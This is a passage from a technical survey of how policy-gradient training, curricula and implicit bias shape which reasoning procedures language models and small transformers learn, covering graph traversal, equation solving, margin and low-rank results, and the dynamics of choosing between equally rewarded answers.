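Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone. On five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. In mixes with closely spaced digit lengths, such as every length from 3 to 9, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the length below it. With wider gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, progress stalled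 between lengths, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

The gap in Theorem 2 is an extreme case of wide spacing. Learning still succeeds in polynomial time because the short examples keep reducing ε, the chance of a wrong step. But the model completes long chains reliably only when ε is around 1/n or less, since up to n steps in a row must be correct. Substituting ε = 1/n into the time bound n²/(cε²) gives n⁴/c. Examples of intermediate length would probably reduce this time, so the condition the proof relies on is probably a poor guide for choosing training data.

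Long plateaus also weaken one of Ran-Milo and colleagues' arguments. They conclude from the levelled-off training curves of their hard-only runs that the runs did not fail for lack of training. But the curves would also have levelled off if the runs were going to improve suddenly much later.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

A curriculum sets the order of learning in advance, instead of leaving it to the gradient as a mixed training set does. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data this can save. In their main example, the input is d bits, and the model must determine whether a hidden subset of k bits contains an odd number of ones. The model selects positions one at a time, updates a running result, and decides when to stop.

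A base model that selects at random finds the whole hidden sequence with a probability of order 1/d^(k+1). A wrong sequence still gives the right answer half the time. A correct first choice therefore raises the chance of reward only very slightly, and detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² samples. Bu and colleagues calculate that one gradient step on the full problem needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum that adds one position per stage needs at most about (k + 1)d². In a simulation with eight bits, three of them hidden, the staged methods converged with 76 samples and direct training with about 1.6 million.

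The order of the problems explains only part of this saving, because at each stage either the reward checks a partial result or the model receives the correct beginning of the solution. Ran-Milo and colleagues object that this gives the learner feedback on partial progress, which a pure outcome reward does not provide. Bu and colleagues describe the graph task as an instance of their general result on curricula. The fit is loose, because the mix of short and long chains in the graph task stays the same throughout training instead of changing in stages.

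### One working procedure or several

Training needs problems within the model's reach in all of these settings, but only the graph task can be solved by either a short or a long procedure. Huang and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance. They also assume that, for short problems, reordering the listed operations or repeating some of them almost never produces the right final state, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model followed the intended steps.

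Bu and colleagues assume that sequences of different lengths never compute the same function. A wrong sequence can earn a reward on a particular input by luck, but it fails on about half of all inputs, so it is not another correct solution. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the steps also match a reference solution. This check excludes lucky guesses but does not compare the lengths of different correct solutions.

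Their results would therefore look the same whether or not policy gradient prefers efficient procedures. The accuracy scores of Qwen and Llama on the equation problems would too, since a model could reach 96% by either a direct or a roundabout method.

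## Whether trained models use the efficient procedure

Finding out which procedure a model has learned requires examining the steps it writes as well as its final answers. Ran-Milo and colleagues did this for one-layer models on the graph task and for a language model on systems of equations.

### Routes through the graph

The graph experiments did not use the theorems' simplifying assumptions. The attention scores and value matrix started as random numbers of about 10⁻⁸, so the untrained model chose almost evenly among all tokens. With n = 12 there are 600 tokens, and only 2 end the rollout. The theorems instead assume a base model that already prefers forward steps to backward ones.

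On 1,000 test examples for each chain length, the models trained on evenly spread starting positions performed as follows:

| Vertices per chain | Correct answers | Solved by chain traversal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

For n = 12, the model therefore solved about 51 of the 1,000 examples some other way, perhaps by skipping a vertex.

The model trained only on starts within four edges of the end did better, solving every test example by chain traversal. One likely reason is that a quarter of its training examples started one edge from the end, compared with one in eleven for the model in the table. An almost random model can learn much more from these short examples than from long ones.

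### What greedy decoding hides

All of these tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so they could not show a random walk that wanders for a long time and eventually arrives.

The slow solution that steps backward 60% of the time almost always reaches the right answer with random sampling. With greedy decoding, it would score zero, because it steps back at every vertex until it reaches the first one, then alternates between the first and second forever.

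A model that steps forward 60% of the time has the opposite problem. With greedy decoding it goes straight to the end and would count as a perfect chain traversal, although it wanders when it samples. The table applies the random-walk model, which ignores jumps, to a start eleven edges from the end. The last column gives the chance that a sampled rollout finishes within 13 tokens.

| Probability of a forward step | Greedy decoding | Average steps when sampling | Finishes within 13 tokens |
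|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Perfect traversal | 11.2 | 99% |
| 0.9 | Perfect traversal | 13.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | Perfect traversal | 43 | 2% |
| 0.4 | Never arrives | 971 | 0.04% |

The high scores show that training made the forward step the most probable one at nearly every vertex, which rules out the backward-leaning walk, but not how close that step's probability came to one. Theorem 2 predicts that it comes arbitrarily close, but only for exact gradients and a restricted model. Sampling rollouts from the trained models and counting their steps would directly test whether this holds for them.

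### A limit on the number of tokens

The tests also limited the number of generated tokens to n + 1, or 13 for n = 12, so every correct answer had to be short. The longest traversal takes n − 1 tokens, which left a rollout from the first vertex room for only one backward step and the forward step that undoes it.

Whether the limit also applied during training matters more. Ran-Milo and colleagues list it among the evaluation settings, right after greedy decoding, and do not say whether it applied to training rollouts. If it did, and unfinished rollouts received no reward, the reward directly favoured speed. A model that steps forward 60% of the time would then receive the reward in 2% of rollouts from eleven edges away and 52% from four edges away. In that case, the experiment would show that policy gradient can find the solution with the highest reward, which is a weaker result than showing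 a bias toward efficient solutions when rewards are equal.

One could tell which was the case from the reward at the start of training. Without a limit, an untrained model with n = 12 takes 300 tokens on average to reach the end of a chain, and it reaches the right one half the time. With a limit of 13 tokens, it finishes only about 4% of its rollouts, so its expected reward is about 0.02 instead of 0.5.

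This problem does not affect the theorems, because their rollouts have no time limit. The proof is therefore the best evidence that policy gradient is biased toward traversal over an equally rewarded walk, and the experiments add less support than one might think from the table of scores.

### A language model on systems of equations

For the equation problems, Ran-Milo and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify whether 100 correct solutions by a fine-tuned language model traced back from the target variable to a known value and then computed forward along the same chain. In an earlier version of the paper, which used simpler equations, GPT-5.1 classified all 100 as doing so. With a sample of this size, the share among all correct solutions could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to 100%.

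This result does not isolate the effect of training, because Ran-Milo and colleagues report no such classification for the model before reinforcement learning. The earlier training data of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct very likely included many worked solutions to systems of equations. If the base model also traced back and then computed, reinforcement learning may only have made it use this procedure more reliably. Ran-Milo and colleagues excluded their 100-million-parameter model from this analysis for a similar reason, since it had already been trained on worked solutions that used the efficient procedure.

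The later problems use values modulo 2, so a model can guess the right answer half the time, and many of the base model's correct answers might follow from faulty reasoning. A comparison would be fairer if it classified all of the base model's solutions, or only those in which every intermediate value is right.

The classification is also a poor indicator of length. GPT-5.1 had instructions to judge the procedure and ignore correctness, with no mention of unnecessary steps. A solution could therefore repeat itself or compute unneeded variables and still count as using the efficient procedure.

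Tracing back and then computing is also not always the shortest procedure. Suppose x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₁ + 1 and x₃ = x₂ + 1, and the target is x₃. A model can start with x₁, find the equation that uses it, compute x₂, and then compute x₃. This visits each variable once, whereas tracing back before computing visits most of them twice. When equations branch, working forward may lead to irrelevant variables, which tracing back avoids.

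The hardest problems, however, have no irrelevant variables to avoid, because their longest dependency chain has 14 steps and so must pass through all 15 variables. Ran-Milo and colleagues print two solutions to such problems in full, and neither solution starts by tracing back from the target. The Qwen model began with the known value x₁₀ = 1 and worked forward to the target, x₁₃, looking back only when it was missing an input. The Llama model began by tracing back from x₁₅, although the target was x₃. The 100 solutions that GPT-5.1 classified in the earlier version came from simpler problems, so these examples do not contradict that result.

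The earlier version also checked efficiency more directly, using problems in which each variable depended on at most one other and the equations formed two separate groups, only one of which mattered for the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 98.91% of the test problems, and every correct solution mentioned only the variables on the path between the known value and the target. Again, there is no figure for the base model to compare with.

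Two training settings may also have influenced which procedure the language models learned. Training rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens, so longer solutions never reached an answer. A small penalty for drifting from the base model also gave an advantage to whatever procedure that model already used.

### Deriving an answer or guessing it

Comparing models that start from the same base model and differ only in their training problems avoids some of these difficulties. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) makes this comparison using problems that a model can solve in two clearly different ways.

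Each prompt contains an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model must find several different inputs that produce the output. One of the functions computes the absolute difference between each digit and the next, and between the last digit and the first. For the output 2222, 40 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are valid inputs, including 2420.

A model can derive these inputs by choosing the first digit and using the equations to work out the rest. For example, if the first digit is 2, the second must be 0 or 4. The model can also enumerate, guessing complete strings and checking each one. For a six-digit output there are a million possible strings, while derivation leaves at most 320 to consider, because there are ten choices for the first digit and at most two for each of the other five.

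Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions in which several inputs can give the same output. They used 18 for training and kept 6 for testing. Training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems with GRPO for 200 updates, limiting each response to 8,192 tokens and applying no penalty for drifting from the base model. Accuracy accounted for 90% of the reward and format for 10%. A response with one of the two inputs correct earned half the accuracy reward, so the model could learn from partly correct responses.

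Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then classified each response as derivation or enumeration. A response that derived most digits from equations but tried a few values for the rest counted as derivation. Pang and Wang also labelled 100 responses by hand, and the classifier agreed with them on 96. The classification included wrong responses as well as correct ones, which avoids the bias of looking only at successes.

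On new functions with the same output lengths and the same number of requested inputs, the model used derivation in 85% of responses and had an accuracy of about 91%. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways:

- **More answers:** the prompt asked for three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs:** outputs had six to ten digits.
- **Longer outputs and more answers:** problems combined both changes.
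- **Length change:** inputs and outputs had different lengths, unlike in any training problem.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was to ask for more answers. On the other three sets, the model used derivation in less than half of its responses. Accuracy fell to 6% with the length change. In most failures, the model kept trying strings until it ran out of tokens. A model can therefore use an efficient procedure on problems like those it trained on but stop using it on harder ones, where efficiency matters more.

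In the graph task, by contrast, models kept using chain traversal on longer chains. The forward step in that task is the same at every vertex, and a one-layer model has little else to base its choice on. A language model can use many procedures, and what it learned on one kind of problem may not determine which it uses on another.

### Adding functions with only one solution

Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with one-to-one functions, in which each output has exactly one input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. The added problems were not harder overall, and they resembled the test problems less because they had a single answer. Even so, the second model used derivation much more often on the harder tests. The table gives the results for the length change in three pairs of runs with different random seeds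 and training samples.

| Training problems | Responses using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several solutions only | 46.0%, 50.8%, 48.0% | 5.7%, 4.1%, 6.0% |
| Half with one solution | 95.1%, 93.2%, 91.6% | 21.6%, 18.3%, 25.2% |

Both models started from the same base model, so the difference in derivation comes from their training. Greater variety does not seem to explain it, because the improvement did not appear when Pang and Wang instead added more functions with several solutions to match the total number. The original pattern reappeared when they repeated the comparison with a new set of functions.

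Using derivation more often explains only part of the gain in accuracy, however. In the last pair of runs, the first model used derivation 48% of the time and had an accuracy of 6%. Even if all of that accuracy came from derivation, the responses that used it averaged only 12.5%. At that rate, using derivation 91.6% of the time would give an accuracy of about 11.5%, less than half of the second model's 25.2%. The second model must therefore also have been better at deriving, unless derivation would have worked much better on the problems where the first model guessed.

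More one-to-one functions did not always help either. Pang and Wang trained models on mixes in which one quarter, one half or three quarters of the problems used these functions. The models used derivation more often as the proportion rose, but accuracy was highest at one half. In a sample of 128 problems on which the three models' results differed, the three-quarters model made errors carrying out its procedure on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the one-half model. The three-quarters model also gave fewer answers than the prompt requested on 11.7%, probably because most of its training problems had asked for only one.

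The first model may also have settled on a procedure before it considered the problem. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its response would use derivation or enumeration. For the first model, which was trained without one-to-one functions, the classifier beat a strict baseline at the start of the reasoning. For the mixed model, it did so only after the model had analysed the function in its response. This is consistent with the first model following a habit and the mixed model choosing a procedure based on the problem, although a correlation cannot show what causes the choice.

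### Credit for ruling out candidates

Pang and Wang explain these results by how much each step narrows the search. If there are |Y| possible answers and |Y*| correct ones, finding a correct answer takes

D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|)

bits of information. For the output 2222 above, D = log₂(10,000/40), or about 8 bits. Rejecting one wrong string leaves 9,999 candidates and provides about 0.00014 bits. Using the first equation, which requires the first two digits to differ by 2, leaves 1,600 candidates and provides 2.6 bits. With a limited number of tokens, harder problems need more bits per token, so derivation continues to work on problems where enumeration runs out of time.

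To connect this with training, Pang and Wang consider the probability p(s) that the current model will succeed from a partial response s. Each new token changes this probability by

Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token)

Pang and Wang show that the policy gradient is the expected sum of Δp ∇log π over the tokens of a rollout, where π is the probability the model gave to each token and Δp is how much the token changes the model's chance of solving the problem. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. If writing down an equation raises this to 70%, that step has a Δp of 0.3, and training makes it more likely. Training makes the model less likely to start guessing if doing so lowers its chance to 10%, a Δp of −0.3. Pang and Wang also prove that GRPO has approximately the same average gradient when groups are large, apart from a scaling factor for each question.

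One-to-one functions make the difference in success rates larger. Suppose guessing and checking a string takes 20 tokens, so a model can try about 400 strings before it reaches the token limit. For the output 2222, which has 40 valid inputs, the model has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. With a one-to-one function and a four-digit output, the chance is 4%. Guessing is therefore a reasonable way to earn at least part of the reward on some of the original problems, but it almost never works on the added ones.

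Pang and Wang tested the explanation in two more ways. They cut the limit on training responses from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens and, in a separate run, added restrictions on the digits, which left fewer valid answers. Both changes increased the share of derivation on the harder tests, although neither gave the best overall accuracy. The first result shows that a token limit can change which procedure a model learns, so it matters whether the limit in the graph experiments applied during training.

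A step's credit in the gradient measures how much the step improves the current model's chance of success, which is not quite the same as the number of bits. Ruling out candidates helps only if the model can use the smaller set. A step that eliminates most candidates can have negative credit if it leads to arithmetic the model usually gets wrong.

The argument also does not explain a preference for short solutions when long ones succeed equally often. The credits in a successful rollout always add up to one minus the initial chance of success. If that chance is 40%, they add up to 0.6, which averages 0.2 per step over 3 steps and 0.002 over 300. If short and long solutions both always succeed, the credits are zero. In the graph task, the walk that steps backward 60% of the time almost always succeeds from any vertex on its chain. Forward and backward steps therefore both have a credit close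 to zero, and the argument does not explain why the walk would become more direct.

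## What is proved about implicit bias in supervised learning

Theorems on implicit bias usually describe which of several equally good solutions training reaches, but most of them concern supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct output.

### The widest margin

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and assigns an input x to one of two classes by the sign of w·x. If we flip the sign of every input in the negative class, w classifies an example correctly when w·x is positive. A common training loss is the sum of exp(−w·x) over the examples. The data are called separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Making such a w longer pushes the loss towards zero, but no finite w makes the loss exactly zero.

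Suppose the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and w = (a, b). The loss is exp(−a) + exp(−2b), and w classifies both points correctly whenever a and b are positive. The loss tends to zero as w gets longer in any such direction, for example (1, 1), (1, 5) or (5, 1), so the objective does not determine which of these directions w takes.

The directions differ in their margin, the distance from the boundary w·x = 0 to the nearest training point. The direction (1, 1) has a margin of 0.71. The direction (2, 1) puts both points at the same distance from the boundary and has the widest possible margin, 0.89.

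Here, gradient flow from (0, 0) has the exact solution a = log(1 + t) and b = ½ log(1 + 4t). The ratio b/a gives the direction of w.

| Training time t | b/a | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 2 | 0.447 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.653 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.839 | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | 0.55 | 0.876 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 0.525 | 0.885 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0 |

At first w moves in the direction (1, 2), because the point (0, 2) is longer and so contributes more to the gradient. That point soon has a large w·x, which makes its contribution exponentially small. From then on, the point with the smaller w·x dominates the gradient, so a and 2b grow at the same rate.

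Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens on every separable dataset. Gradient descent follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·x ≥ 1 for every example, which points in the direction of the widest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. In the example, ŵ is (1, ½) and ρ(t) tends to (0, log 2).

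The theorem assumes a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and a sufficiently small fixed step size. Its conclusion does not depend on the starting point, unlike the example of the equation x + 2y = 5, where gradient descent ended at the solution nearest to its start.

Convergence is very slow. The error in direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. In the table, b/a is 0.05 above its limit at t = 10⁶ and 0.025 above it at t = 10¹².

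The implicit bias also depends on the training algorithm. When Soudry and colleagues trained a classifier with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each parameter, the classifier still fitted all the training data but did not converge to the widest margin.

### Networks with more layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Many standard networks without bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its input) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers.

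Longer parameter vectors give larger outputs, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest value of the correctly signed output by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. They call the result the normalised margin. They prove that a smoothed version of it,

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

never falls once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. The loss must again have an exponential tail. The proof covers gradient flow, and also gradient descent if the network is smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU activation because its graph has a corner.

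However, the normalised margin need not reach its maximum. Lyu and Li prove only that the limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at every maximum but also at some other points. For example, suppose a network has four parameters and is trained to make its output on a single example, ab + 2cd, positive. The normalised margin is ½ if a = b and the other two parameters are zero, whereas it is 1 if c = d and the other two are zero. But the gradient for c is proportional to d and the gradient for d is proportional to c, so if both start at exactly zero they stay there, and the normalised margin approaches ½. Few random starts set both to exactly zero, but the example shows why guaranteeing the maximum margin requires more assumptions.

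### Low rank, and whether a norm explains it

A different bias appears when a model fills in the missing entries of a matrix. Infinitely many matrices fit the observed entries, and the useful ones often have low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few patterns. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly each pattern contributes, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

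One way to fill in the missing entries of a matrix is to write it as a product of two others and train both factors by gradient descent. The product is equivalent to a two-layer network without activation functions. Even when the factors are large enough to represent any matrix, training from small initial values tends to find one of low rank.

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* proposed that gradient descent finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) if the steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. The paper proved this for gradient flow when the matrices that describe the measurements commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Measurements of individual entries do not generally satisfy this condition.

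Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, instead calculated how each singular value changes during training. With N factors, its speed is proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N)

where σ is its current size, multiplied by how strongly the gradient pushes on it. Suppose the gradient pushes equally on two singular values, one of size 1 and one of size 0.01. With one factor they move at the same speed. With two factors the small one moves 100 times more slowly, and with three factors about 460 times more slowly. A few singular values therefore grow large while the rest stay near zero, and more so in deeper networks. The calculation assumes gradient flow and a balanced start, in which neighbouring factors match in size, as they approximately do when training starts near zero.

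In experiments with many observed entries, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also had the lowest rank, so the two explanations made the same prediction. With fewer entries, Arora and colleagues found that training lowered the effective rank, a continuous version of rank, even though this made the nuclear norm larger than necessary.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) constructed a matrix completion problem in which minimizing the nuclear norm conflicts completely with getting close to low rank. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), and only x is missing. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. The matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x grows, and at x = 10 its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099.

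For half of all random starts, the product of the factors has a positive determinant (for a 2 × 2 matrix, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two). Gradient flow from a balanced start never changes the sign of the determinant. Every matrix that fits the data has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, where x is the unobserved entry, so training from a balanced start with a positive determinant can approach a fit but never reach one. As the observed entries approach their targets, the determinant stays positive only if x times the small bottom-right entry exceeds about 1. When that entry is 0.01, for example, x must exceed about 100. If the loss tends to zero, x therefore goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix, while its effective rank falls towards 1. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does tend to zero for two factors that start from a small multiple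 of the identity matrix, and they observe the same in experiments with more factors.

This does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which covers only cases where training converges to a matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) refutes it with a 4 × 4 counterexample. Gradient flow starting infinitesimally close to zero converges to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 also fits the data. Rank therefore describes the bias better than the nuclear norm does, at least for these networks.

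### Which token attention selects

Margins also describe which tokens attention learns to select. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied one attention layer with a fixed output rule. This rule gives each input token a score for how much it helps the correct answer. Training adjusts only a query vector p. The attention weight on a token depends on the dot product of p with the token's key, and the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring token. As with the linear classifier, putting all the weight there requires an infinitely long p, and many directions of p work.

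In one of their examples, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the two others have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). A long enough p in the direction (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (−0.1, 1) selects the best token. Gradient descent converges in direction to (−0.1, 1), which separates the best token's key from the others by the widest margin. This does not require a loss with an exponential tail, because the softmax inside attention provides one.

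Convergence from every starting point requires a single training example and equal scores for all tokens except the best one. In more general problems, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence only from suitable starting points. Attention may then settle on a token that scores higher than its nearest competitors but not highest in the input. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) extends the approach to self-attention and nonlinear output rules.

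In the graph task, finding the edge that leaves the current vertex also means selecting a token. But the margin theorems start from given scores that already determine which tokens are worth selecting. With an outcome reward, a forward step and a backward step can both lead to the right answer almost every time, so the reward doesn't mark the forward edge as better.

### Whether gradient descent is needed at all

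Large networks may do well on new data for a reason other than implicit bias. According to what is often called the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so almost any method of finding one would work.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this by replacing gradient descent with guess and check, which draws parameters at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Networks trained by pattern search, which changes parameters by trial and error without computing a gradient, were also about as accurate.

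The evidence comes from very small problems, with 2 to 32 training images from two classes in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues. If random networks labeled each image by an independent coin toss, about one in four billion would get all 32 right. Similar images tend to get the same label, which improves the odds, but guessing still quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows.

Theoretical results since then are mixed. In matrix factorisation, randomly guessed solutions have been proved to generalise worse as the factors get wider, until gradient descent does better, but to generalise better as the number of factors grows. *Deep lifts* (2026) still defends the volume hypothesis, arguing that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

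The volume hypothesis could also explain the graph task. In the restricted model of Ran-Milo and colleagues, with γ set to zero and α and β drawn at random between zero and some large number, the model traverses the chain if α is clearly larger than β. If β is larger, the model mostly steps backward, but it still almost always succeeds as long as it reaches the end before making a stray jump. On a chain with ten edges, a rough calculation shows that this requires α to be more than about nine-tenths of β. Among settings with a nearly perfect reward, those that produce traversals therefore outnumber those that produce backward-leaning walks by about ten to one, and by more on longer chains. A method that picked a successful setting at random would usually find the efficient procedure too.

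But this does not explain why training needs short examples. About half of the settings in the range traverse the chain, however long the training chains are, so guess and check would find one within a few tries. But when every chain is long, policy gradient stays near its starting point for an exponentially long time. In this model, the gradient clearly affects whether training succeeds, but the efficiency of the result might be due as much to how common traversals are as to the gradient.

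### Supervised Transformers that can learn different algorithms

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice between procedures more explicit. The task is to decide which vertices of a graph are connected by a path. The model has to answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps.

A simplified Transformer with L layers can solve this exactly for graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two connected vertices. Its algorithm is equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix, which records which pairs of vertices share an edge. Once the model has computed which vertices are within k edges of each other, it can combine three such steps to find which are within 3k. Two layers are enough for a diameter of 9, and seven for a diameter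 of 2,187.

The alternative is a heuristic that uses only the number of edges at each vertex. It can do better than chance, since well-connected vertices are more likely to belong to the same large group, but it ignores paths. Ye and colleagues prove that which of the two the model learns depends on whether most of the training graphs are within its capacity, because those graphs push it towards the algorithm and graphs beyond its capacity push it towards the heuristic. In experiments, both the simplified model and standard Transformers learned the exact algorithm when the training set contained only graphs within capacity.

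This resembles the need for short examples in the graph task, but for a different reason. Long chains in the graph task provide almost no gradient, whereas graphs too large for the connectivity model provide a strong gradient in the wrong direction, so adding them to a training set can do harm. The heuristic is also the worse of the two procedures, because it gives wrong answers even on graphs the model could solve exactly, so the theorem explains when training finds a correct procedure but not how it chooses between two correct ones.

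*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) comes closer to studying a choice between correct procedures. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state after each. A light switch is a simple example, since each press turns the light on or off. If the light is off at first, one can find out whether it is on after many presses by following every change, or by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd.

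Counting is a shortcut because a Transformer can add up all the presses in parallel. The paper proves that, for a very wide range of automata, a model can replace the step-by-step simulation with a shortcut that uses far fewer layers than there are input symbols. For some automata, the number of layers need not grow with the input. In experiments, gradient-based training produced these shortcuts.

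These solutions need few layers, but the experiments do not show a preference for them over step-by-step simulation. A shallow model that answers in one pass cannot simulate a long sequence one symbol at a time, so any accurate solution has to be a shortcut.

When a model writes out its steps, supervised training usually specifies them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that one-layer Transformers can learn to find paths in trees, including trees they have not seen. In one version of the task, the model first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it. The task fixes this two-stage procedure, so gradient descent only has to find weights that carry it out, not select between it and shorter or longer procedures.

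### Margin and rank do not measure steps

None of these theorems ranks solutions by the number of steps a model generates, and such a ranking is hard to derive from them. Margin results compare solutions by the size of their parameters, which depends on how the model is parameterized. In the restricted graph model, the traversal with α = 20 and β = 0 has a parameter norm of 20, while the walk with α = 20 and β = 20.4 has a norm of 28.6, so a preference for small parameters would favour the traversal.

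But one could build the same model with β = 20.4 + δ and train δ instead. The traversal would then have a longer parameter vector than the walk, although the rollouts of both would be unchanged. Low rank has a similar limitation, since it describes a matrix and not how many times a model applies it. The connectivity theorem does concern algorithms, but its model always produces its answer in one pass. By contrast, Theorem 2 of Ran-Milo and colleagues directly concerns the probability of a forward step.

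## How policy gradient chooses between equally rewarded answers

In the graph task, a model builds its answer through repeated steps that share parameters. Removing these steps makes the problem of choosing between equally rewarded solutions small enough to solve exactly.

### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model chooses among three answers, each with its own logit. Answers 1 and 2 earn a reward of 1 and answer 3 earns nothing, so the expected reward is J = p₁ + p₂. Under exact gradient flow, each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and J. For a correct answer this difference is 1 − J, which equals p₃:

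dθ₁/dt = p₁p₃

dθ₂/dt = p₂p₃

dθ₃/dt = −p₃(1 − p₃)

The likelier of the two correct answers therefore gains faster. To see where this leads, take exp(−θ₁), which changes at the rate −exp(−θ₁)p₁p₃. Since p₁ is exp(θ₁) divided by the softmax total Z, the exponentials cancel and leave −p₃/Z. The same calculation for θ₂ also gives −p₃/Z, so the quantity

exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂)

never changes during training.

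Let the probabilities start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with each logit equal to the logarithm of its probability. Then exp(−θ₁) is 2 and exp(−θ₂) is 3.33, a difference of −1.33. The three rates above add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. The wrong answer can disappear only if θ₁ grows without limit, which sends exp(−θ₁) to zero. Because the difference stays at −1.33, exp(−θ₂) then approaches 1.33, and θ₂ stops rising at about −0.29. Answer 1 therefore ends with all the probability.

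| Training time | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.812 | 0.182 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0000005 |

This calculation doesn't depend on length. If answer 1 is a 300-step solution and answer 2 is a 3-step solution, the 300-step solution wins because it started out more likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect, in which the gradient scales each answer's update by its current probability, so the more probable of two correct answers dominates.

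The table also shows how slowly answer 2 disappears. Late in training, its probability falls only like 2.7/√t, while the probability of a wrong answer falls like 1/(2t). At time 100, the model is right 99.4% of the time and still gives answer 2 in 18% of cases. A developer who stopped training then would see a model that has kept both solutions.

The split between the correct answers also depends on p₃, the probability of the wrong one. Both rates contain p₃ as a factor, so if the model never fails, neither logit moves and the split doesn't change. If the two correct answers start with equal probability, they stay equal and end at one half each, though with sampled rollouts, random variation would soon make one more likely than the other. With large groups, GRPO's rescaling changes only the speed of learning in this example.

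### An update that preserves the ratio

A small change to the update rule removes the winner-take-all effect. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies a method in which a critic estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The actor then adds a multiple of this estimate to the action's logit, without multiplying it by the action's current probability as the plain gradient does.

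In the three-answer example with exact estimates, the actor raises θ₁ and θ₂ by equal amounts, so the probabilities of the first two answers stay in the ratio 5 to 3 and end at 0.625 and 0.375. Hu and colleagues start with all weights at zero, which makes every action equally likely. With that start, the two answers would end at one half each, which is the optimal policy with the highest entropy (the most even spread over the best actions). When each state has its own logits, this method coincides with natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

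Their main theorem covers a more general setting, with linear models, estimated values and a single unbroken run of experience. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a)/Q(a) )

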